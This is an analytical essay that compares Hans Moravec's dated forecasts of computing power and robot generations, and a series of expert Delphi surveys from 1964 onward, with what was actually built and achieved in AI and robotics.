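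Even on the stricter 32-bit measure, the forecast has more or less come true. Nvidia launched its RTX 4090 graphics card in 2022 at $1,599, with a peak rate of about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. In today's money, $1,000 from 1998 is worth around $2,200. The buyer still needs a computer to put the card in, but an error of that size is small for a forecast made 24 years earlier.

For memory, Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes. He expected computers to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The RTX 4090 has 24,000 megabytes, about 1/4,000 of his estimate. Either he greatly overestimated how much fast memory an intelligent machine needs, or cheap hardware is not yet adequate by his standard.

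### Robots at one MIPS

Cheap hardware produces humanlike robots only if someone can program it. Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do, and that a long stall in computing power explained the field's disappointing first decades. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed the stall to shrinking budgets for computers. AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets fell about as fast as computers improved, so a typical AI program ran at around 1 MIPS for 30 years.

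After 1990, prices could not fall much further, and the power available to each program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years, programs learned to read print and take dictation, and Navlab drove across the United States. Moravec also wrote that a program with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS a patch of grey, and one with 100 MIPS a road.

Chess is Moravec's best evidence. Computer companies wanted publicity, so they lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the stall, and chess programs improved steadily from 1956 to 1997 while robotics struggled.

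Moravec also used chess to check his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the world champion Deep Blue beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and Moravec could have defended a tenth or a thousandth just as easily, so the check rules out very little.

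### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy answered the first essay within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. But he thought the computers of 1976 could, with good enough programs, achieve it and perhaps human-level vision too. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

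McCarthy also disputed Moravec's claim that researchers already knew "brute force solutions to most AI problems", calling it "simply false". If they did, he argued, a slow computer would only make the solutions take longer. Using Moravec's arithmetic, he calculated that applying a thousand operations to a million-pixel picture, at 160 seconds per operation, would take a PDP-10 about 44 hours and a newer model about nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should be able to show the method working on a single picture.

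This is a good argument, and Moravec left the disputed sentence in his 1978 version, but that version also contains a partial answer. Moravec explained there that his vehicle's program needed several minutes for each image, and that he often had to process tens of images to find out whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so a single test would have taken days or weeks. Good methods can't be found quickly when testing is this slow. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) allowed that the hardware might already be sufficient for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing".

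### Hanson's questions

Hanson asked what was supposed to set the pace of AI progress. If it was the power of the typical researcher's computer, then firing most researchers and giving their computers to the rest should speed up AI. Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the others would provide them with a hundred times more power, about seven years' advantage, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the remaining researchers would still be better off.

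Moravec then gave an example in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every year. In year 20, each researcher has the 100 million MIPS needed for full AI. If their employer fires all but ten and buys those ten supercomputers, they have enough power in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson noted that the example lacked a rule for how discoveries depend on people and machines. If extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

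Moravec still thought computing power set the pace "under current circumstances", but he had conceded that the date also depends on how many people are trying things, which no one can predict from a chart of computer prices.

Hanson also asked about the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because they thought computer speed limited those fields, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that the researchers had made "a giant mistake" by studying only the conscious surface of thought, and that the rest of thought needed both enormous speed and terabytes of knowledge. He hoped that a robot industry would pay for collecting the knowledge.

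### Learned programs

Later progress supports Moravec on the importance of scale. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025), who works on testing AI systems, describes how, in 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power beat the clever computer vision designs he had spent months on at Oxford. He considers Moravec's 1976 and 1998 essays vindicated.

McCarthy was also right that ideas were missing, and Moravec did not guess which ones. In 1998 he thought that more specialised ways of organising a program were "much superior for robots" to neural networks, programs that are loosely modelled on brain cells and adjust themselves to examples. Neural networks are what eventually worked. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a recent interview, Moravec says that AI is broadly on the track he predicted but that he had expected programmers to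 write its abilities module by module. Some people still think that ideas are the main thing missing. In a discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay about the brain as a computer, its author argues that a thousand graphics processors could already run a thousand brain-sized agents if anyone knew the right algorithms.

Training also takes far more computation than Moravec allowed for. He did foresee that manufacturers would train programs on large computers and copy the results into robots, and he suggested that the factory's computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about a billion times more computation to train than it uses to classify one picture, and quotes a 2020 estimate that training a leading system could cost $100 million. When a commentator suggested in 1998 that AI might be worth a $20 million computer,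 Moravec replied that the investment would have to be in the hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw the need for it. Companies later bought expensive computers for AI, though Moravec had expected the field to wait for cheap ones.

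## Moravec's dated generations of robots compared with what was built

Moravec dated his forecasts for robots as well as computers, and he revised the dates often. Between the mid-1970s and 2003, he moved his forecast of when machines would match people from the 1980s to about 2050.

### From ten years to fifty

Moravec's first estimate was about ten years, which he later described as conditional on a crash programme like Apollo. No such programme began, and by the end of the 1970s he was allowing 20 years for a computer of human power. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) wrote that such power would be cheap by the end of the century and that "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010". The essay is sometimes dated 1981, but its copyright line reads 1978.

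Moravec arrived at the year 2010 by comparing technology with evolution. He reckoned that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to get to simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to get to people. Technology seemed to be taking the same steps in 30 years each, with electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, which put the next step at 2010.

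This reasoning holds only if the machines of 1980 were about as clever as a simple vertebrate, and Moravec later decided that they weren't. In *Robots*, the notes for a talk, Moravec (2000) rated the Stanford Cart of 1980 as sluglike and the robots of 1990 as comparable to a medium-sized insect or the tiniest fish. If robots reached the level of a simple vertebrate in 1990, the same reasoning gives 2020 at the earliest.

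By 1991 Moravec had settled on the 2030s for robots that reason like people, so the date of 2040 in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) was not new. In 2003 he thought humanlike robots might be available within 50 years, a longer wait than the 32 years he had expected in 1978.

### What *Mind Children* forecast for 2010

People often credit Moravec's 1988 book with forecasting human-level AI by 2010. For example, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec presents the book and projects "strong AI" for "2010 or thereabouts".

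Moravec predicted in the book that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, $10 million supercomputers would match the brain's 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Virginia Tech's connected Macintoshes were already fast enough in 2004.

Moravec's dates for complete machines were later. According to the publisher's description of *Mind Children*, he expected human equivalence within 40 years, or by 2028. Readers disagree about whether the same phrase in the book refers to intelligent machines or only to computers. But he also described a robot that, in half a century, would work alongside people, reason much better than they do, and perceive and move roughly as well. That implies a date of about 2038, close to the one he gave in the 1990s.

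The mistake is understandable because Moravec believed that programs would follow hardware, so his date for the first adequate computer can look like his date for the first humanlike mind. But he expected programs to follow the computers that ordinary researchers could afford, and few of them could spend $10 million on one. He did forecast smart machines by 2010, but that was in the 1978 essay.

Moravec misremembered the book too. His online preface, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), and his 2004 recollections both give the price of the personal computer as $10,000, ten times the figure in the book. In 2004 he also gave its date as 2020 or 2030. Gwern gives the correct price. The error makes little difference to Moravec's score, because hardware has met both targets.

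According to a reader's review of *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted on page 23 that a general-purpose robot usable in the home would be available within ten years. In 1998 he admitted that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house, and called this the "one big exception" to near-term projections that had otherwise held up well. The small companies he had been counting on had failed to attract customers. He added, "But, this time for sure!" and set out a new schedule.

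### Four generations

Moravec's schedule had four generations of what he called universal robots. These were mobile robots that an owner could program for almost any simple physical chore, much as a personal computer runs whatever software its owner installs. The table combines the dates from his 1991 version of the schedule with the computing power from his 1999 article.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparable animal | What it should do |
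|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage, but only as its programs specify |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Adapt to its surroundings and learn slowly from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulation and learn by imitation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 million | Human | Reason, generalise and outperform people at any work |

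The mouselike robot would have several ways of doing each step, each with a number for how desirable it was. Small "pain" programs would lower the numbers of recent choices after a collision, and "pleasure" programs would raise them after a job well done. An owner could also train the robot by telling it "good" or "bad". The monkeylike robot would do most of this learning in a simulation of the kitchen, where it would bang its elbow on a cabinet until it learned to avoid the mistake.

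For most of the 1990s, Moravec kept the same dates but raised the computing requirements. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gave requirements that were a third to a fifth of those he gave in 1999. By 2003, each was ten times its 1994 level.

Moravec made two predictions about the lizardlike robot, and the first nearly came true. In 1999 he wrote that by 2010 "we will see" mobile robots as big as people that were capable of simple chores. A convincing demonstration would satisfy that prediction, and PR2 came close to providing one. The California company Willow Garage began selling this wheeled robot, which had two arms and was roughly human size, for $400,000 in 2010. Researchers at Berkeley had already programmed one to fold towels it had not seen before, which it did reliably at about 25 minutes a towel. Moravec also wrote that "perhaps by 2010" there would be robots that people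 could program for almost any simple chore. PR2 was a research machine that needed experts to program each new task, and no robot on sale in 2026 meets this description either, so the second prediction was optimistic by at least 16 years. Moravec was also partly wrong about the robots' form, since small disc-shaped machines took over some of the vacuuming.

Moravec expected the mouselike robot by 2020, but nobody was selling one then. By that year, however, reinforcement learning was a standard technique in robotics laboratories. In this method, which is very close to Moravec's pain and pleasure programs, a program adjusts its choices according to rewards and penalties. Rehearsal in simulation, which he had not expected until the 2020s, was also standard by then. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube after training entirely in simulation, though it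 often dropped the cube. Moravec had expected each method to improve robots that were already doing useful work everywhere, but both methods arrived before any such robots existed.

Moravec's forecast date for the monkeylike robot, 2030, has not yet passed. Engineers now commonly use simulation to teach robots to walk, and language models can produce explanations of the purpose of candles on a dinner table, which was Moravec's example of what such a robot might tell its owner. Neither amounts to a robot that looks around an unfamiliar kitchen, builds its own simulation of it and practises in it before cooking.

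Moravec's humanlike robot is not due until 2040, so it is too early to judge that forecast. In 1991 he thought such machines and their successors could run society without people some time after 2050. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* discusses a similar possibility, that AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Their disagreement is partly about what robots can do.

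In the 1998 preface, Moravec gave a good reason to doubt his own timetable. He had assigned each generation a decade because computing power was rising steadily. But by his figures, evolution took 300 million years to get from tiny insect-like ancestors to something lizardlike, then 150 million to reach mice, 70 million to reach monkeys and 50 million to reach people. He concluded that his schedule was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". Dividing the 40 years from 2000 to 2040 in the same proportions puts the lizardlike robot in about 2021 and the other three within the following two decades. He seems to have accepted that the schedule was too bold in the short run, because the notes from 2000 put the first universal robots at 2020.

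### The 2008 reprint

*Scientific American* published *Rise of the Robots* in 1999 and reprinted it in a 2008 special report on robots. The 2008 version changed some of Moravec's figures but kept his dates.

| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Power comparable to a guppy's brain | 1,000 MIPS | 10,000 MIPS |
| Lizardlike robot | 5,000 MIPS | 20,000 MIPS |
| Mouselike robot | 100,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS |
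| Shortfall of a typical personal computer against the human brain | a million times | 10,000 times |
| Time needed to close the gap | 30 or 40 years | 20 or 30 years |
| First universal robots | perhaps 2010 | perhaps 2010 |
| Robots with human intellect | 2040 | 2040 |

The change to the guppy's figure looks like a mix-up. The 1999 article gives 0.1 grams as the weight of a goldfish's brain, but in 2008 that weight is given for a guppy's. At Moravec's rate of about 67,000 MIPS per gram of brain, 0.1 grams needs nearly 7,000 MIPS, which is roughly the new guppy figure. The lizard's figure also moved much closer to the mouse's, with no explanation.

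More importantly, whoever changed 5,000 to 20,000 left the date alone in the same sentence, which forecasts universal robots "perhaps by 2010", then two years away. Moravec had been giving 2020 since 2000, so the old date was probably an oversight and shouldn't count as a new forecast. It is easy to mistake for one, though, because when the magazine put the article online, the editor's note above it listed 2008 as the original printing date and omitted 1999.

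### The navigation head and the robot vacuum

Moravec planned to pay for all this by selling simpler machines first. His laboratory would build a "navigation head", a basketball-sized unit with cameras and a computer that a manufacturer could fit to existing factory carts, forklift trucks and floor cleaners. After a customer led the vehicle along a route once, it would repeat the route by itself, reliably enough to meet Moravec's six-month standard.

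In 1998 Moravec expected vehicles of this kind by about 2000. In October 2000 he wrote that the head was likely within three years. In February 2003 he and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh to make self-navigating vehicles, and Moravec expected its first cart in about a year. He reported in a 2008 article that Seegrid had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007.

These machines were "tuggers", which pull loads around warehouses and factories, and they worked much as he had said they would. A person walked the tugger through the route once while four wide-angle stereo cameras on its head captured the surroundings. The program picked a few thousand distinctive patches from each view, estimated their positions in three dimensions and added them to a chain of maps, which covered a tunnel-shaped area about 30 metres wide along the route. The tugger compared its camera views with these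 maps on later trips. It tolerated changes in lighting and objects that had moved, and needed no wires or markers.

Moravec predicted the right kind of machine, but his 1998 plan had it arriving about seven years too early. His sales forecast was further off. In 2000 he projected large industrial markets for robots like these by 2005, but by 2007 his own company had sold twelve. The tuggers also used about 5,000 MIPS. In 1999 he had thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for reliable navigation and 5,000 would run a robot capable of almost any simple chore.

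Moravec expected a robot vacuum cleaner for about $1,000 to come next. In 1999 he imagined one low enough to fit under furniture, which would learn its way around the home, clean unoccupied rooms, and return to a docking station to recharge and empty its dust. The preface dates small home vacuums to 2005. The notes from 2000 give 2005 in the summary but 2010 in the list of milestones.

iRobot launched the Roomba, a robot vacuum for the home, in 2002, before either date. But the early Roomba had no map, and in 2008 Moravec called it "a simple beast that moves randomly". By 2018 iRobot was selling a model, the i7+, that mapped the home, recharged itself and emptied its dust into its dock, for $949. Moravec's forecast of a robot that fit his full description was up to 13 years too early, though he got the design and the price nearly right.

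Moravec's business plan also had the order backwards. He expected profits from industrial robots with good maps to pay for cheaper household ones. By leaving out the map, iRobot was able to sell vacuums five years before Seegrid sold its first dozen tuggers. A vacuum that wanders at random eventually covers most of the floor, and a missed corner matters little.

### Why reasoning came before chores

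Moravec expected robots to master perception and movement first and reasoning last, although he had pointed out how easily computers reason. He expected the AI industry to keep improving reasoning programs until they were "quite superhuman", while roboticists worked separately on seeing and moving, so he did not think those programs would stay weak until the 2030s.

Moravec thought it would take a long time to connect reasoning programs to robots. In 1991 these programs worked on small amounts of clean information that people had prepared for them. They had so little other information that, as Moravec wrote, a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Pictures from a robot's cameras were too noisy and too large for such programs to use. He thought the solution was the monkeylike robot's simulation of its surroundings, which would already contain tidy, labelled facts,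 such as that a knife was on the counter. In an example he gave in 1994, someone tells the robot that the water is running in the bathtub. The robot adds the water to its simulation, finds that the tub will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap.

Language models instead learned from text, without cameras or a simulated house, that an unattended bathtub will overflow. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since done research-level mathematics. In the 2026 interview that Huxiu summarises, Moravec admits he had not expected neural networks to become able to pass the Turing test so quickly. In 1991 he had listed them among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

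Neural networks have since become central to robotics too, but robots have much less data to learn from. Language models could learn from centuries of writing, much of it collected on the internet, but nobody had kept a comparable record of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Moravec foresaw the need to gather this kind of experience, and in 1999 he expected the work to take thousands of programmers and many robots sent out to collect it. He thought the investment would follow once robots were earning money at simple chores. Without such robots, robotics had no cheap source of data. No household robot can yet reliably find the tap in an unfamiliar house and turn it off, even though a chatbot can explain why the bath will overflow.

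Text turned out to supply enough knowledge of the physical world for reasoning programs to move beyond narrow subjects. Moravec got the order wrong because he thought general reasoning depended on a robot's knowledge of that world, so robots would have to come first.

### Moravec's own test

Moravec's central assumption in the 1999 article was that enough computing power could produce human abilities. If this was wrong, he wrote, people would someday find particular animal or human skills that "elude implementation in robots" even when the robots' computers matched a whole brain. Scientists would then have to look for some ability that brains have and computers lack, but he saw no evidence of one.

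Whether robot computers now match a brain depends on the measure. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on very low-precision numbers, 20 times Moravec's figure for a person. On ordinary 32-bit numbers it can do about 8 × 10¹². If each of those operations counts as one instruction, that is 8 million MIPS, less than a tenth of his figure for a person but more than his figure for a monkey. Its memory is 128,000 megabytes, which by his rule of one megabyte for each MIPS is enough only for a mouse.

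By any of these measures, Jetson Thor has at least 25 times the computing power Moravec allowed for the lizardlike robot. A robot can also send harder problems to a data centre by radio, as Shakey did, although the delay makes this less useful for quick movements.

These robots most clearly fail at handling ordinary objects in places they have not seen before. This is not quite the failure Moravec's test describes, because he used animals to rank computing power, then gave each generation human chores that its animal could not do. A lizard, for example, cannot take out the garbage. Monkeys are a fairer comparison, since they have good hands and can pick up almost anything small enough to hold. Robots with more processing speed than Moravec assigned to a monkey still can't match that, though this comparison ignores memory.

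Crude hands and sensors may explain some of the robots' shortcomings, and better touch sensors would certainly help. But in 2008, people at Stanford used remote control to make PR1, a forerunner of PR2, tidy a living room, which the robot could not have done on its own. Moravec seems to have been right that mechanical bodies were already adequate for a lot of simple work.

A better defence is that the computing power that mattered was the power available for training, rather than that of the robot's own computer. Training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it, and robotics laboratories in 2008 had far too little. On this view the programs did have to wait for hardware, but the hardware was in data centres. Robots have also been getting better at handling objects as training has grown, which would be surprising if some essential principle were missing.

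Moravec set no limit on how long programmers might take to catch up with the hardware, so his test can't prove him wrong on any particular date. But by his own figures, ordinary desktop computers in 2008 had twice the power of his lizardlike robot, and 18 years is a long delay for programs that he expected to follow the hardware.

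## Expert surveys on robots from 1964 to the present

Moravec worked out his dates from his own assumptions about computers and brains. Other forecasters have asked groups of experts, hoping that individual mistakes would partly cancel out. Many of these surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again.

### How a Delphi survey works

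The RAND Corporation, a research company in California, developed the method in the years after the Second World War. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) traces it to a 1948 experiment in predicting the winners of horse races, though no record survives of how accurate the predictions were.

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They recruited six panels of experts and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons.

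In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the experts to list likely developments. In the second, each expert divided 100 percentage points among several future periods for every item on the list. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to calculate the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance of having happened. They reported the median, or middle year, and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. In the third round, they told the panel where it broadly agreed and asked experts with very different dates to explain them. In the fourth, they shared some of the explanations and asked for dates again.

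A median could move a long way during this process. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000, and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer couldn't tell how much of this shift came from persuasion, because they had also reworded the question and people had joined and left the panel.

The answers usually get closer together from round to round. In this study the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size, though for the automation panel it shrank only to about three-quarters. Such agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Kuwahara and colleagues explain that people who are unsure anchor their judgement to the group's average. They conclude from earlier research that pressure to conform decisively influences the consensus, and that nobody can claim Delphi is more exact than other ways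 of forming a group opinion.

The median also doesn't show how many people disagreed. Nineteen people returned the automation panel's last questionnaire. If all of them answered an item, the median was the tenth answer, and the nine later answers could all have been "never" without changing it. The quartiles show more of the disagreement, but four people could still have answered "never" without changing the later quartile. Gordon and Helmer discussed the objection that their method is unfair to the "far-out predictor", who may turn out to be right. They thought the method dealt with this in principle, since dissenters can argue their case to the panel, but admitted that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons.

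Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes a case from Japan's national Delphi surveys. Japanese experts gave 2015 as the median date for cloning livestock from ordinary body cells, shortly before scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Some of the experts may well have expected an early breakthrough, but a median cannot show this. In 1971 an earlier panel had given 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. In the Japanese original, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), Yokoo advises against reading much into that date, though it looks accurate, because it means only that about half the experts thought such cloning possible in the long run.

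### RAND's robot servants

The automation panel estimated dates for 25 developments, including the widespread use of robots to collect refuse, inspect sewers and work as "household slaves". The median date for this item is usually reported as 1988. Gordon and Helmer show it only as a peak on a chart, but 1988 fits their text, which lists the items in order of median date and places this one between an item dated 1979 and one dated 1990.

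Their own summary is less consistent. Its picture of 2000 includes "many menial robot services", as the median implies, but it mentions household robots only in its picture of 2100, next to fully automated highways. Perhaps they thought housework would take much longer to automate than refuse collection. The panel could not give separate dates because the questionnaire put all three jobs into one item. One respondent complained that the descriptions were so vague that people who agreed about the technology could end up at opposite ends of the range.

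The panel was also small and kept changing. Ten people answered each of the first two questionnaires, 15 the third and 19 the fourth. The participation rates in the report's appendix suggest that about 26 people took part in at least one, and that only four answered all four questionnaires. Some were volunteers from the other panels. The whole study had 82 respondents, 42 of whom worked for RAND or advised it. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

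Gordon and Helmer noticed that uncertainty grew steadily as forecast dates got further away. When the median was 24 years away, as it was for the robots, the quartiles were on average about 16 and 40 years away. Experts were typically 90 percent confident that an event would happen within 1.8 times the median time. Applied to the robots, these averages give quartiles of about 1980 and 2004, and 90 percent confidence by about 2007. The panel's answers about the robots may have been more or less spread out than this, but most members would probably have been surprised that people still do most of their own housework in 2026.

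By 1988 sewer inspection had come closest to the forecast. Crews were sending cameras through pipes, but a person at the surface teleoperated them. The Roomba, the first home robot to sell widely, came 14 years after the median date and only cleaned floors. No robot on sale in 2026 can do a servant's work, so the forecast was much too optimistic. If the panel was imagining a general-purpose servant, it was also wrong about the kind of robot that would vacuum.

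The panel took the prospect seriously enough to consider a law protecting household and service jobs from automation. The law was the only one of ten measures against unemployment with a negative average rating for desirability.

The same panel expected a machine to score above 150 on standard IQ tests by 1990, only two years after it expected robot servants. Computers that could read a wide range of such questions in ordinary English and answer them arrived only in the 2020s, more than 30 years later than forecast, and robot servants have still not arrived. The panel seems to have thought the two about equally difficult, although Simon had written four years earlier that engineers were much further from replacing the eyes and hands.

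### Surveys in the 1970s

In 1972 Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 years. The median answer therefore falls between 1992 and 2022, probably in the second half of that period.

The first group was clearly too optimistic. People still argue about whether the AI systems of 2026 think as well as an adult, but hardly anyone in early 2022 would have said that such a system existed. The 42 percent who expected to wait more than 50 years therefore gave the best answer. They were the largest of the three groups, but a reader who saw only the median would miss them.

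Michie asked about intelligence, which need not include a robot's ability to see and handle things, and he apparently didn't ask how confident people were. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005.

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues listed products that AI might make possible and surveyed experts in the field using the Delphi method. They asked when each product would exist as a prototype and as a commercial version, and whether its applications were possible and desirable. Two of the four researchers worked at Lockheed and two at SRI, including Coles, who two years later gave his own forecast of 50 to 100 years for an intelligent robot.

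Asking for two dates was an improvement on RAND's robot question, which covered only "widespread use." If a RAND forecast was wrong, readers could not tell whether the forecasters had misjudged the technology or the customers.

Production engineers were optimistic too. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes a conference paper on a Delphi survey by the International Institution for Production Engineering Research. The engineers reached good agreement on 94 forecasts, 24 of which pointed to a computer-run automatic factory well before the end of the century. Their median dates were 1980 for the wide use of software that would automate and optimise every step in making a part, and 1985 for the full automation of complete plants.

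These engineers knew their subject, and factories are the easiest place for robots. But in 2026, four decades after the date they gave for fully automated plants, most factories still need people for some assembly and handling. A few plants run for long periods with nobody on the floor. Kuwahara and colleagues warn that specialists often give rather optimistic estimates of developments they are involved in, and recommend also asking well-informed people who don't work on them.

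### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971, each covering about the next 30 years. These surveys use two rounds of questions and are far larger than RAND's. Germany copied the approach in the early 1990s.

In 2009, as part of the ninth survey, twelve panels of experts reviewed the first five surveys and rated each topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". Yokoo reports that about 70 percent of the topics had been at least partially realized.

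The panels behind the 70 percent figure did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because they often could not say exactly when something had been achieved. A technology that experts expected in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. The organisers also chose the topics, and presumably left out many they thought absurd. The figure mainly shows that the organisers were good at picking developments that would happen sooner or later.

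The reviewers also applied the category "partly realised" generously. In 1992 experts predicted that AI technology that imitates the brain's thought processes would arrive in 2017. In 2009 the reviewers judged this partly realised and listed it among 13 topics that had arrived more than five years early. The list also included space tourism around the Earth, although only a handful of very rich people had paid for a trip by then.

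Forecasts did well in health, life science, safety and the environment, but badly in transport and energy. A high share of the information technology topics had come true in full. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, but in transport the reviewers often blamed cost as well.

Yokoo gives no verdicts on individual robot topics. The closest example with a full set of dates is a system to keep city traffic flowing smoothly, which appeared in all five surveys.

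| Survey | Topics | Responses | Date forecast for city traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 1983 |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2003 |

The experts kept pushing back their forecast for the system. In 1971 they expected it in 12 years, and in 1992 they still expected it to take another 11. By the ninth survey, the organisers had split the subject into smaller topics, including automatic driving to make better use of expressways.

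Of these five forecasts, the reviewers judged only the 1982 version partly realised and the others not realised, even though the 1982 version seems harder to satisfy than the first two. It called for widespread use in cities of more than half a million people, whereas the 1971 and 1977 versions only required such systems in cities of more than a million. If the reviewers were inconsistent about nearly identical wording, small differences in the success rate between fields probably mean little. The low rate for transport is more believable, because forecasters repeatedly postponed their predicted dates.

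In each review, 20 to 30 percent of the topics that experts had expected to come true after the review date had already done so, at least in part. Many of these were in life science. In the 1992 survey, experts placed 46 life science topics after 2009, but the reviewers found that 29 of them had arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and space, which also had many topics with distant dates, only one or two arrived early. Yokoo thinks Delphi surveys are generally bad at predicting sudden breakthroughs, and these figures support that view. If household robots depend on a breakthrough in learning, experts could predict them either too early or too late.

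The surveys were also meant to influence the future. Japan's science minister wrote in 1994 that they helped the government make policy, and Kuwahara and colleagues compare this with the original oracle at Delphi, which gave guidance as well as predictions. RAND's researchers had considered in 1964 whether a forecast could help cause the events it predicted, but did not believe their own study would change history.

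### Housework in ten years

*The Future of AI Technology and Housework* (Nagase, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2024) reports a Delphi survey of 65 experts in Japan and the United Kingdom. The survey asked how far automation could take over each of 17 kinds of domestic work, and at what price. On average, the experts expected that within ten years automation would save 39 percent of the time people spend on these tasks.

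This is a better question than RAND's because it separates the tasks and can have a partial answer. It is also less demanding. A dishwasher saves time even though a person loads it, and online ordering can save a trip to the shop without a robot in the customer's house, so the forecast could come true without anything like a mechanical servant. The ten years end by 2034 at the latest, so it is too early to score the forecast.

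The experts' background made a large difference to their estimates. Japanese men gave significantly lower estimates than British men for 12 of the 17 tasks. After Nagase and colleagues controlled for other differences between the experts, the gap remained for men doing research and development in Japanese companies. Japanese experts also generally expected lower prices, so they were not more pessimistic about everything.

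Nagase and colleagues suggest that the state of the Japanese industry explains part of the gap, but they also looked at who does the housework. Time-use surveys show that Japanese men do a small share of it, and interviews with the experts suggested that some of the men had little interest in the subject. Men who rarely cook or clean may therefore give less thought to what a machine could do for them. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and inexperience could easily have the opposite effect, since someone who has never tidied a child's bedroom may underestimate how hard it is.

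Company engineers also know what their own products can't do. Their low estimates are a counterexample to the warning that specialists tend to be too optimistic about their own field. If housework changes little by the early 2030s, their forecasts will have been better, whatever their reasons. For now, the result mostly shows that the average depended on the mix of people on the panel.

### Laundry, Lego and a race

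AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers in a single round in 2016. For 32 fairly narrow tasks, it asked how many years it would take until each had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get a machine to do it, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

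Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be done by then, and judged that ten had been. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as fast, they would have scored about 0.26 or 0.27.

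That is a good result, though some of the verdicts were subjective, and a task that a laboratory could have done but never tried would count as a failure. Some errors also cancelled out in the total. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at robotics and playing games.

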